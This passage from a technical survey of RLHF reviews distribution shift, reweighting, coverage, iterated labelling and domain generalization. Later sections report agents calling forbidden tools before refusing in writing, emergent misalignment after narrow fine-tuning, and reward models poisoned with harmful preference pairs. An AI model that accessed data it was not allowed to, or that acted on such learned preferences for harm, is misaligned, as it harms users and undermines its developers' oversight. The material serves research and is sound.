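| Source of the responses | Short | Medium | Long | Best-fitting change in score per step in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | +1.8 |
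| Trained policy | 1% | 49.5% | 49.5% | −0.8 |

Most of the starting policy's useful pairs compare a short response with a medium one, and the medium one usually wins. The reward model therefore learns to reward length, and training makes long responses common. By then, most useful pairs would compare a medium response with a long one, and the reward model that best fits them would penalise length. More comparisons from the starting policy would only estimate the +1.8 reward for length more precisely.

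Given unlimited data, a reward model with a separate score for each length would learn the right scores from either policy's responses. With limited data, its scores could still be wrong, because only about 1% of the starting policy's pairs compare a medium response with a long one.

### Weighting the old comparisons

One remedy is to keep the old labels and give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. This is importance weighting, a standard statistical correction for data drawn from the wrong distribution. The reward model's loss on each pair is multiplied by

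w = [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × [π(b | x) / π₀(b | x)],

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the starting policy that wrote the responses. If both responses have become ten times likelier, the pair counts 100 times. If one has become ten times likelier and the other ten times less likely, it counts once. In the example with three lengths, each medium–long pair gets a weight of 49.5 and each short–medium pair a weight of about 0.02, which changes the best fit from +1.8 to −0.8.

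The drawback is variance, because a few pairs can dominate the result. Suppose 50 of 10,000 pairs have a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of about 0.5. The effective number of pairs, commonly measured as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is then only about 200. Flattening reduces the problem by raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. An exponent of 0.5 turns a weight of 100 into 10 and raises the effective number of pairs to about 5,700, but it leaves the correction incomplete.

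Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper bound on the weighted reward model's excess loss that is proportional to the largest possible weight. The bound typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of pairs, so a largest weight of 100 could require 10,000 times as much data as a largest weight of 1 for the same guarantee.

Recalculating the weights after every policy update would take too much computation, so the researchers worked in stages. In each stage they trained the policy on 100,000 samples, reweighted the original labels, and retrained the reward model on them. They also reset the reference model in the KL penalty to the latest policy at each stage. They used a public reward model with 8 billion parameters to supply the labels and to score the trained policies against reference responses.

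| Task and policy | DPO | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Weighted method, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

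The gains are large for summaries and small for chat. With GPT-4.1 nano supplying the labels and judging the results, the win rate for Pythia 1B's summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

The weights may explain little of this improvement. For language models the researchers used an exponent of 0.001, which turns a weight of 100 into 1.005. Both responses in a pair would have to become about 10²³ times less likely for the pair to lose a tenth of its weight. In a separate run, changing only the reference point of the KL penalty raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. This fits the earlier finding that reference resets can help without any change to the reward model. No reported run retrained the reward model with equal weights, which would have isolated the effect of weighting.

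Ackermann and colleagues found clearer support in a toy problem, where they used a very small reward model and a policy that chose points on a plane, and did not flatten the weights. Ordinary training stalled, while the weighted reward model became more accurate near the current policy and led to an almost optimal policy in three stages.

Weighted preference optimisation, an earlier method, applies a similar idea to DPO but uses only the current policy's probability as the weight. Suppose the probability of one response has risen from 1% to 10% and that of another has stayed at 50%. The correct weights are 10 and 1, but this method gives the second response five times as much weight as the first. Weighted preference optimisation beat ordinary DPO in only three of the six comparisons by Ackermann and colleagues.

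### Coverage

Reweighting works only if the data contains the right kinds of response in the first place. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, study this condition, called coverage. They assume that the starting policy wrote the responses in the dataset, and they measure coverage by the largest value of

π(y | x) / π₀(y | x).

A value of 1,000 means the new policy writes some response 1,000 times as often as the policy that produced the data. Global coverage requires this ratio to stay below a constant, C_global, for every possible policy. Every possible response must then have a probability of at least 1/C_global under the starting policy. Local coverage requires the ratio to stay below a constant, C_local, only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting policy.

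The main theorem limits how far a trained policy can fall short of the best one, counting both the true reward and the KL penalty. If ε is the average squared error of the learned scores on the starting policy's responses, the limits are proportional to

C_global × √ε for DPO, and C_local × √ε for RLHF.

C_local is never larger than C_global, so RLHF has the stronger guarantee. The difference arises because, as described earlier, DPO's loss restrains the policy only on responses in the dataset.

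One proof that DPO can fail uses three responses. The starting policy writes only the first two. Suppose β = 0.1 and DPO's implicit scores for those two are both 0.1 points too low. DPO still ranks them correctly, but the implicit score is β times a logarithm, so each probability is e^(−0.1/0.1), or 37%, of what it should be. The remaining 63% goes to the third response, which nobody has judged. Under RLHF, giving the third response any probability would make the KL divergence from the starting policy infinite, so the optimised policy never writes it as long as the reward model's scores have an upper limit.

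The theorem explains why DPO needs more varied data than RLHF, but not how large the difference is in practice. A real language model gives every response some probability, so C_global is finite but enormous. C_local can be enormous too. If scores lie between −5 and 5 and β = 0.1, the theorem allows the RLHF policy to diverge from the starting model by up to 100 nats. A policy within that limit could always give the same response, even one whose starting probability was about 1 in 10⁴³.

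Some methods that learn from fixed data compensate for poor coverage by rating unfamiliar responses pessimistically. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives a guarantee without this pessimistic step, which takes a lot of computation. Under that guarantee, halving the permitted shortfall in performance requires about twice as many comparisons. The guarantee still depends on how well the data covers the relevant policies.

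### Fresh samples without fresh labels

Song and colleagues call training "online" if the policy writes new responses during training, whether or not anyone labels them. They used this distinction to design hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on new samples from the current policy. HyPO therefore needs no reward model and no new labels.

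They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to judge the results.

| Policy | Method | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

On general chat, HyPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 26.0% to 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. DPO lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. These experiments show that controlling divergence on fresh samples helps, but they did not vary the coverage of the data. PPO still produced better summaries than HyPO, so scoring new responses probably helps further.

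*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) reached similar conclusions by comparing supervised, contrastive and reinforcement learning methods. Contrastive methods, such as DPO, raise the probability of one response relative to another. According to Song and colleagues, the paper found that combining a contrastive loss with responses from the current policy worked best. The paper's explanation is that both are mode-seeking, meaning that they concentrate probability on some good responses instead of spreading it over all of them.

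### Collecting new labels in rounds

The most direct remedy is to have people judge the current policy's responses, then retrain the reward model and the policy. Anthropic's researchers did this repeatedly in 2022 because their reward models were unreliable for high-scoring responses, which were rare in the existing data. Meta also kept collecting new human labels for Llama 2 in 2023. These projects showed that the approach was feasible but did not show which parts mattered.

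Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled them. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model and optimised the policy against it with PPO, using a very weak KL penalty.

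After the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at large divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained with every design the researchers tried.

Training the reward model on data from all rounds worked best. One reason may be quantity, since by the fourth round there were 4,000 comparisons in total and only 1,000 from the latest round. When the researchers sampled 1,000 comparisons from all rounds, the results were only slightly better than with the latest 1,000, which suggests that most of the extra benefit came from having more data. Fresh data also helped even when the amount of data was the same, as the latest 1,000 comparisons gave much better results than the first 1,000.

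Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting each round from the supervised fine-tuned model worked best. Policies that continued from the previous round could not recover once they had over-optimised, even with a better reward model, partly because their responses had become less varied. Restarting removes the over-optimisation but also discards useful progress. Averaging the old and new policies' weights was a compromise, and its results improved steadily over the rounds.

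Collecting labels during training also changes how a method should treat uncertainty. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) describes offline and online versions of one method that handle over-optimisation differently. The offline version treats unfamiliar responses as bad, which is safer when the data is fixed. The online version can treat them as possibly good, because the policy will then write them and new labels will correct any mistake. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, points out that online preference data can still only cover what the model itself produces, so annotators can't prefer an excellent response if the policy never writes it.

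### Using the policy's progress as a label

Human labels are expensive to collect in every round. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, propose a method that needs none:

1. The current policy writes responses, and the reward model ranks them.
2. DPO trains a new policy on the ranked pairs.
3. The old and new policies answer the same prompts, and the method labels the new policy's response as the better one.
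4. These pairs update the reward model, which then ranks responses for the next policy.

The labels in step 3 are right only if the new policy is actually better. If it has learned to exploit the reward model, the labels train the reward model to score the exploit highly. Mutual-Taught has two safeguards against this: it keeps the version of the new policy that most often beats the old one, and it discards pairs in which the new response scores far below the old one. Both rely on the old reward model, so neither can detect that model's existing errors.

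Mutual-Taught raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 23.1% to 54.1%, while three rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model raised it to 47.2%. On Arena-Hard, Mutual-Taught scored 38.4% and the repeated DPO scored 34.7%, although Mutual-Taught's answers there were also 19% longer.

Updating the reward model probably explains only part of this lead. The first Mutual-Taught policy, trained before that update, already had a win rate of 38.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with 33.6% for the first round of repeated DPO. Other differences in training must account for that gap.

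### Choosing which pairs to label

A developer with a limited budget can try to label only the most useful pairs, which is called active learning. *CoAct* (2026) describes several common rules for choosing them. One selects prompts where the policy's responses are least predictable. Another selects pairs where the predicted preference is closest to 50%. A third applies the two rules in turn.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also favours near-ties, because their outcomes are the hardest to predict. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information a label gives about a score gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one response wins. A label on two equally good responses is therefore about 5.5 times as informative as a label on a pair whose scores differ by 3. The paper reports consistent improvements in reward model accuracy and best-of-n results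 over existing selection methods.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) introduces two rules for choosing which pairs of answers to label. Several language models answer each prompt, and a reward model estimates a lower and an upper limit for the quality of each answer. The rules then select two answers whose quality is likely to differ widely. The resulting datasets gave comparable or better results with as little as one sixth of the labels.

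These findings can both be right, because the best pair depends on what the developer wants to learn. Near-ties help a reward model score two responses precisely. But annotators disagree about them more often, and a policy gains little from learning which of two similar responses is slightly better. Pairs with a wide gap in quality have more reliable labels and give the policy a clearer example. They can also reduce the risk of likelihood displacement in DPO.

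Selecting which responses to label may matter less when they come from the current policy. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares a two-stage selection rule with random selection in online DPO, using the same budget for each, and finds random selection hard to beat. One possible reason is that almost any pair of current responses is relevant to the policy, so careful selection adds less. ActiveUltraFeedback selects from a more mixed pool written by many models. This reduces the number of labels needed, but does not by itself keep the data close to what the policy writes.

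### Referring unfamiliar pairs to a stronger judge

A developer can get better judgements during training, rather than collecting labels in advance, when the reward model cannot score a response reliably. LLM judges that reason before deciding are often more accurate than reward models but much slower. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites results from the hard part of RM-Bench, where the judge DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time, compared with 46.6% for a leading 8-billion-parameter reward model.

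The method sends only some of the pairs to a stronger judge, so it has to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. A reward model may predict a 50–50 split because people are divided, in which case the judge's answer adds little. Or its prediction may be uncertain because the pair is unlike its training data, in which case a judge that generalizes better can help.

To separate the two, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model that compares two responses and outputs an initial estimate of their score gap, g, and a measure of unfamiliarity, u. The value of u is close to 1 for familiar pairs and grows as a pair's internal representation moves away from the training data. The model's final estimate of the gap is g/u. If g = 2, a familiar pair with u = 1 gets a predicted preference of 88%, and an unfamiliar one with u = 4 gets 62%. The program calls the judge whenever u exceeds a threshold. It then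 computes each response's advantage for reinforcement learning by averaging the estimated gaps between that response and the others to the same prompt.

The reward model was less accurate on pairs with a higher u (less familiar pairs), as the method requires. With the same number of judge calls, using u to choose which pairs to send to the judge improved benchmark accuracy and the trained policies more than choosing pairs at random. But u measures only unfamiliarity, so it cannot reveal a bias that runs through all the training data, such as a preference for longer answers.

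### Comparing the costs

The remedies differ in whether they need new judgements and in what else they require.

| Method | New judgements | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | None | Retraining the reward model, which added 19% to training time in one experiment |
| HyPO | None | Sampling from the policy throughout training |
| Mutual-Taught | None from people | Retraining the reward model on both policies' responses |
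| Iterated RLHF | New labels in every round | A new reward model and policy run in every round |
| ActiveUltraFeedback | As little as one sixth of the usual labels | Responses from several models, and estimates of uncertainty |
| Referral to a judge | Judge verdicts on unfamiliar pairs | Delays while the judge reasons |

At 50 cents a label, the price in Ghafouri and colleagues' example, 1,000 new comparisons cost $500. The number of judge calls can grow faster, because eight responses to one prompt form 28 pairs. 10,000 prompts therefore give 280,000 pairs, and sending a tenth of them to the judge takes 28,000 calls.

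The measured gains are not directly comparable because the studies used different policies, baselines and judges. But new judgements can provide information that reweighting the old ones cannot. In the earlier clinical-notes experiment, 1.6% of the starting policy's notes contained several invented vital signs, so about 32 of 1,000 random pairs would include such a note. Importance weighting can make those 32 labels count for more. If the trained policy writes such notes 20% of the time, about 360 of 1,000 new pairs from that policy would include at least one.

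## When users and tasks differ from the training data

Users can take a policy beyond its training data by asking for something that annotators never judged. This shift comes from the prompts, unlike the shift in responses that the policy's own training causes, and a developer may not discover it until after release. A kind of request that never appears in the data adds nothing to the training loss, so the policy's behaviour on it depends on what it learned from other requests. Hou and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that supervised fine-tuning generalizes to new problems if the solution methods those problems need were common enough in the training examples. The guarantee does not cover methods that were rare or absent.

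A request can differ from the training data in its topic, the user's language or background, the length of the conversation, or the need to use tools. Most measurements concern new topics.

### New topics

Until 2023, almost all research on RLHF tested models on the same kinds of prompts they had been trained on. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, trained to summarise Reddit posts, on news articles. It also tested instruction-following models on prompts from other sources, including requests with several steps. GPT-4 judged the responses. RLHF gave better results than supervised fine-tuning on both familiar and new kinds of prompts, and its advantage grew as the prompts differed more from the training data. But when the researchers sampled 16 responses to the same prompt,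 the responses were much less varied after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning.

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) extended this comparison to five methods of preference training: DPO, PPO, GRPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. ORPO combines imitation of the chosen response with a preference loss and needs no starting policy for comparison. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano preferred Llama-3.1-8B's summaries to human-written ones after Llama was trained on Reddit data alone.

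| Training | Reddit posts | News articles | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-trained model) | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 25.7 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods with a fixed dataset, such as DPO, specialise too much in the training topic. However, the size of the drop in performance from Reddit posts to news can be misleading. DPO, PPO and GRPO did about equally well on news, and DPO had the largest drop because it did so much better on Reddit posts. PPO did better on news than on Reddit posts, partly because it left the model worse at summarising Reddit posts than it had been after supervised fine-tuning. The result for DPO also depended on the rest of the training procedure.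 Another DPO run on the same Reddit data, which differed in its use of supervised fine-tuning, fell from 85.2% to 38.3%.

The ranking of methods did not hold for the second model, OLMo-3-7B. With only Reddit data, DPO's results on the two kinds of text differed by no more than 1 point, while GRPO's fell by 8.3 points. The study therefore doesn't identify a method that reliably transfers best.

The researchers also trained models on answers from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested them on a cooking forum. Win rates on the two forums differed by no more than about 8 points, partly because the judge was lenient. Models trained on the engineering forum sometimes answered cooking questions in an engineer's style, and the judge still rated the answers helpful. When the researchers instructed the judge to penalise answers that didn't suit the forum, these models' win rates fell by 3 to 4 points.

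In the safety experiment, the models were trained on requests about cybercrime and tested on requests about violence. The safety score was the share of responses that OpenAI's moderation system did not flag. After GRPO, Llama scored 43.9% on cybercrime and 39.5% on violence, compared with 38.4% and 32.9% before any training. The drop between topics is small, but the model had not learned to respond safely even on the topic it was trained on. KTO without prior fine-tuning worked better for OLMo, which scored 74.5% on cybercrime and 76.5% on violence.

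### What adaptation recovered

The remedy that needed the fewest resources was to include examples from the new topic in supervised fine-tuning. Adding human-written news summaries to the Reddit ones raised Llama's win rate on news from 36.1% to 57.3%, about as high as DPO, PPO and GRPO reached with preference labels from Reddit. The order also mattered, as fine-tuning on news first and Reddit second gave a 56.4% win rate on news, compared with 35.2% for the reverse order.

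Pseudo-labelling had a larger effect. A stronger language model, the teacher, writes a response to each prompt on the new topic. The method labels that response as chosen and the existing human-written response as rejected. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's news summaries gave a win rate of 83.4% on news, and DPO with the corresponding pairs gave 78.5%. Using only a tenth of this data made almost no difference.

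Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the benefit came from the teacher's skill or from the news articles. When they trained on the teacher's summaries of Reddit posts instead of news articles, win rates on news were only 44.2% for supervised fine-tuning and 62.9% for DPO. Matching the topic therefore mattered more than the quality of the writing. Pseudo-labelling also raised safety scores on violence above 95% for most methods. Among the methods without reinforcement learning, the exception was DPO on OLMo, which lowered the score from 95.6% after supervised fine-tuning to 63.1%.

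However, the summaries became less varied. On a scale where 0 means that every summary of an article has the same meaning, Llama's diversity was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning on Reddit data and 0.24 after DPO. With pseudo-labels, it fell to 0.07 or 0.08 for the methods that use a fixed dataset but stayed above 0.2 with PPO and GRPO. About 10% of the summaries followed one of the teacher's templates, which opens with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of human-written summaries.

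Some of the 83.4% may also reflect the preferences of the language model that judged the results. Another language model wrote the training summaries, and the researchers compared the judge with people only on the question-answering task. Human readers might like the repeated template less.

### Reward models on unfamiliar comparisons

A reward model can also lose accuracy when the comparisons come from different annotators with different instructions. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* for weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. The setup simulates a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

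The researchers trained a small reward model, the teacher, on half of a preference dataset. The teacher then labelled the other half, and a larger model, the student, trained only on those labels. They did this with three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and tested each student on all the datasets in its category. The table shows how many pairs the reward models ranked correctly in one case, with a 1-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student from the Llama family.

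| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, trained on HelpSteer3 | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, trained on the teacher's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Large model, trained on HelpSteer3's original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Large model, trained on the dataset in the column | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

The student model did well on HelpSteer3 but hardly better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. Across all the datasets and two model families, students were on average 1.0 point less accurate on familiar data than a large model trained on the original labels. On unfamiliar data, they were 6.4 points less accurate than a large model trained on that data.

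Most of this shortfall came from training on one dataset and testing on another. A large model trained on the original labels was still 5.2 points behind in that setting, so the weak teacher's errors added only 1.2 points. Better labels on the same prompts and responses would have helped little.

Students beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 tests on unfamiliar data, by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 1.2 points on familiar data. In some cases, however, the improvement disappeared on unfamiliar data. A Llama student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its teacher by 3.1 points on that data but showed no gain on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. The title's claim therefore holds for particular pairs of datasets and for the distance from the best achievable accuracy, but not for the average gain over the teacher.

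Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset overwrites general features from pre-training. Their remedy, ANCHOR, adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = preference loss + λ × average squared distance between the student's hidden states and those of a frozen copy.

The frozen copy is the student before training, and the penalty applies to the last layer's hidden states for the response tokens. In the example from the table, ANCHOR raised accuracy to 77.6% on HelpSteer3, 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful and 71.8% on UltraFeedback. It reduced the average shortfall on unfamiliar data only from 6.4 to 5.5 points, because it cannot supply information missing from the training dataset. When Qwen models were trained on HelpSteer3, the anchored student was 2.6 points less accurate than its teacher on Anthropic Helpful.

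### Languages, groups of users and longer conversations

Preference data under-represents most languages and many groups of users. InstructGPT's data was almost all in English, and the domain-shift study by Karouzos and colleagues used only English. The study's results may not apply to other languages, for which models also have less pre-training text to generalize from.

A change in who uses the model can make old labels wrong even if the prompts stay the same. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer the more direct of two replies. The reward model will score directness highly for everyone. If only 30% of the model's eventual users prefer directness, those scores will contradict most users' preferences. The same difference in values causes split votes among annotators, but here the training data contains too few votes for less direct replies to reveal it.

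*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) names geography and demographics as causes of such shifts. Sahu and Wells test their method on different mixtures of preference criteria, which represent a change of population but do not measure how much real populations differ. Le and colleagues compare datasets labeled by different people, but the prompts and responses also differ, so the drops in accuracy cannot be attributed to the annotators alone.

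Long conversations also differ from the training data. A preference label usually compares two replies to a fixed history, so it does not record whether a reply helps the conversation several turns later. The histories are short, too. Le and colleagues report average prompt lengths of 162 tokens in Anthropic's helpfulness data, 182 in UltraFeedback and 565 in HelpSteer3. Ten exchanges of 300 tokens each would make a 3,000-token prompt, much of it written by the policy itself, including any earlier mistakes or flattery.

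Neither Karouzos and colleagues nor Le and colleagues varied the number of turns. The closest evidence comes from a large Llama reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data. It ranked 67.8% of HelpSteer3's pairs correctly, compared with 79.3% for a model trained on HelpSteer3. HelpSteer3's prompts are about 3.5 times as long as those in Anthropic's data, but differences in length, response style and annotation rules could each explain some of the gap.

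### Tasks in which the model acts

Developers increasingly deploy language models as agents, which can search databases, change records or run programs. An agent acts by writing a tool call, a short piece of structured text that another program executes. Most preference pairs compare written replies to a user. These pairs can teach a model to refuse in words without containing any examples of tool calls it should not make.

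Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models that were at or near the frontier in early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models had simulated tools for work in areas such as finance, education and law, and users asked them for data that they should not access. All six models sometimes called the forbidden tool and then refused the request in their written reply. Even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised, this happened in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs (about 5%).

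The share of runs without a forbidden call depended heavily on the wording of the system prompt. Across three versions, one urging caution, one neutral and one encouraging tool use, it varied by 21 percentage points for the most stable model and by 57 for the least stable. A separate program that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks of private data, but the models attempted the calls just as often.

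The benchmark scored only the final written reply, after all tool calls had finished. A model may therefore have called a tool, received private data and then refused. That would be a late refusal, not a contradiction between what the model wrote and what it did, but in a real system the model would already have accessed the data.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tests whether written refusals transfer to tool calls more directly than *Mind the GAP*, which did not vary the training data. It trains models on refusals that contain no tool calls. In three combinations of model and training recipe, harmful tool calls became less common and the models still made 95–99% of legitimate calls. With the same recipe, Llama-3.2-3B made only 81% of legitimate calls, Mistral-7B stopped making them, and Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated fragments of tool calls. Each combination had only one run. Refusal training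 can carry over to actions, but a developer has to measure the actions to know whether it did.

### How narrow data can change behaviour broadly

The failures so far involve too little generalization, but training can also generalize too much. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models then behaved badly on unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want. Their open-ended test questions included what the model would wish for and what it would do as ruler of the world.

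Training a reward model to prefer harmful medical answers can make it prefer harmful answers on other subjects too. Suppose the model represents harm in general with a feature of strength 2, and harm in medical advice with an additional feature of strength 1. It then trains on medical pairs in which the harmful answer is always chosen. Each feature's weight grows in proportion to its strength, so the weights become 2c and c. The harmful answer's score advantage grows by 2 × 2c + c = 5c on medical questions and 2 × 2c = 4c on all others, so the new preference for harm is 80% as strong outside medicine as within it.

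The model could fit the medical pairs using only the medical feature, but that feature's weight would have to reach 5c, and the total change in the weights would be more than twice as large. Examples of good advice on other subjects would also prevent the spread, because they would push the general feature's weight back down.

Research on real models is consistent with this. Puri and Prakash (2026) report in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* that Soligo and colleagues (2026) showed that a narrow solution exists and that a KL penalty can make a model learn it. However, the general solution fits the training data better for the same size of parameter change. Other work cited by Puri and Prakash found emergent misalignment after training on reward-hacking examples from which researchers had removed all harmful content.

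Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible. The effect appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping early often avoided it. When they fine-tuned on medical data, early stopping prevented the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

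*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, citing experiments with other training data. It also reports that measured rates change substantially when the same outputs are scored with a different judge or threshold, and that some tests confuse misalignment with a general loss of ability. Differences between studies may therefore come partly from measurement. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the harm varies by question. The model's internal response to a question before the narrow training helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterward.

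### A thousand harmful preference pairs

Puri and Prakash tested whether reward models are vulnerable too. They further trained two public reward models with 8 billion parameters each, based on Llama and Qwen, on 1,000 pairs of responses about either medicine or finance. In every pair, the response labelled as better gave plausible but harmful advice. One pair concerned a person with credit card debt whose new employer would match pension contributions. The sound response recommended contributing enough to get the full match, and the harmful one recommended holding off.

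They then tested the models on pairs about eight subjects. A different language model wrote these pairs, to rule out the possibility that the models were recognizing the first one's style. Before training, the Llama reward model never scored the harmful response higher. It did so in 86.0% of pairs on the seven other subjects after training on medical pairs, and in 97.3% after training on financial pairs.

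The change would be hard to detect with a standard benchmark. The Llama model's overall score on RewardBench 2 fell by only about 5 points, and it still scored higher than the unmodified Qwen model. Its accuracy on safety fell by 7 to 11 points, but its preference for safe responses did not reverse, so the model had learned to prefer a particular kind of harmful advice rather than harm in general. On pairs built from Betley and colleagues' open-ended questions, it preferred the harmful response 17% of the time after medical training and 37% after financial training.

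The control used 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one. The resulting reward model preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of the test pairs, far below the other results. The harmful answers tended to be less specific and more reassuring, and so were the politer answers in the control, which may explain why the model still preferred some harmful advice.

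The benign training also shrank the average score gap in favour of the sound response from 37 points to 3. Training on harmful labels shrank the gap too, before the model began scoring the unsound response higher. After 10 of 63 training steps, the gap was down to 8 or 9 points, but the model still favoured sound advice in more than 90% of pairs. A thousand harmless pairs can thus rescale a reward model's scores on subjects they don't mention, and a policy trained with the same KL penalty weight would then follow those scores much less closely.

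The researchers also trained the corresponding language models on the harmful pairs.

| Share of pairs on which the model favours the harmful response | Llama, 8B | Qwen, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model before training | 25% | 23% |
| Language model after supervised fine-tuning | 54–56% | 46–47% |
| Language model after DPO | 67–71% | 30–31% |
| Reward model after training | 88–98% | 92–96% |

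Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than language models. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of model need different measures. For language models, they checked which response had the higher average log-probability per token, which depends on wording as well as on any preference for harm. DPO's implicit score would have been a closer match. When the language models wrote their own answers, 1–8% were misaligned after supervised fine-tuning, and none of 800 were after DPO.

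The experiment did not include training a policy against the altered reward models, so it does not show how much of the preference for harm a policy would pick up. Nearly all the results also come from single runs with reward models from one developer.

### Training for the worst nearby distribution

Distributionally robust training tries to prepare a model for shifts before they happen. Instead of the average loss over the dataset, it minimises the highest average loss over every distribution close to the dataset:

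minimise over θ: the maximum, over all P with D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ, of the average loss under P.

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, P₀ is the distribution of the training data and D measures how far another distribution P is from P₀. The radius ρ is the largest shift the developer wants to guard against. A radius of 0 gives ordinary training. The loss can be the reward model's or DPO's.

If D is KL divergence, the worst distribution multiplies each example's weight by e^(loss/τ), where τ depends on the radius, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose 90% of the pairs are a common kind with a loss of 0.30 and 10% are a rare kind with a loss of 1.35.

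| Radius ρ (nats) | Largest share the rare kind can reach | Worst average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.41 |
| 0.04 | 20% | 0.51 |
| 0.15 | 30% | 0.62 |
| 0.51 | 50% | 0.83 |
| 2.30 | 100% | 1.35 |

With a radius of 0.51, the model trains as if half of its users made the rare kind of request. This protects those users if they become more common, but it can make the model worse for everyone else. The developer must choose the radius without knowing how users will change.

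Robust training with KL divergence only reweights the data, so, like importance weighting, it cannot cover a kind of request that the dataset lacks. If the dataset has no pairs in Swahili, Swahili gets a weight of 0 no matter how large the radius is.

Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to move the data to turn one distribution into another, so nearby distributions can contain requests that differ slightly from those in the data. But the developer has to define the distance between two texts, and that definition may not match what people consider similar. As *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, the choice of distance, as well as the radius, determines which shifts the method covers.

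Robust training can also amplify wrong labels. A model that gives the better response a 74% chance of winning has a loss of 0.30 if the label is right and 1.35 if it is wrong. These are the losses in the table, so if 10% of labels are wrong, a radius of 0.51 would give those labels half the total weight. Like MaxMin-RLHF, the method cannot be used to distinguish a neglected group of users from a group of wrong labels.

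Researchers have tried to specify the likely shifts more precisely. *TPO* (2026) sets separate limits for changes in the mix of groups, in the prompts within each group and in people's preferences between the responses. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) guards only against uncertain preferences, on the grounds that developers control the prompts and responses they collect. But developers do not control what users will ask later, so this method does not protect against shifts to new topics and tasks.

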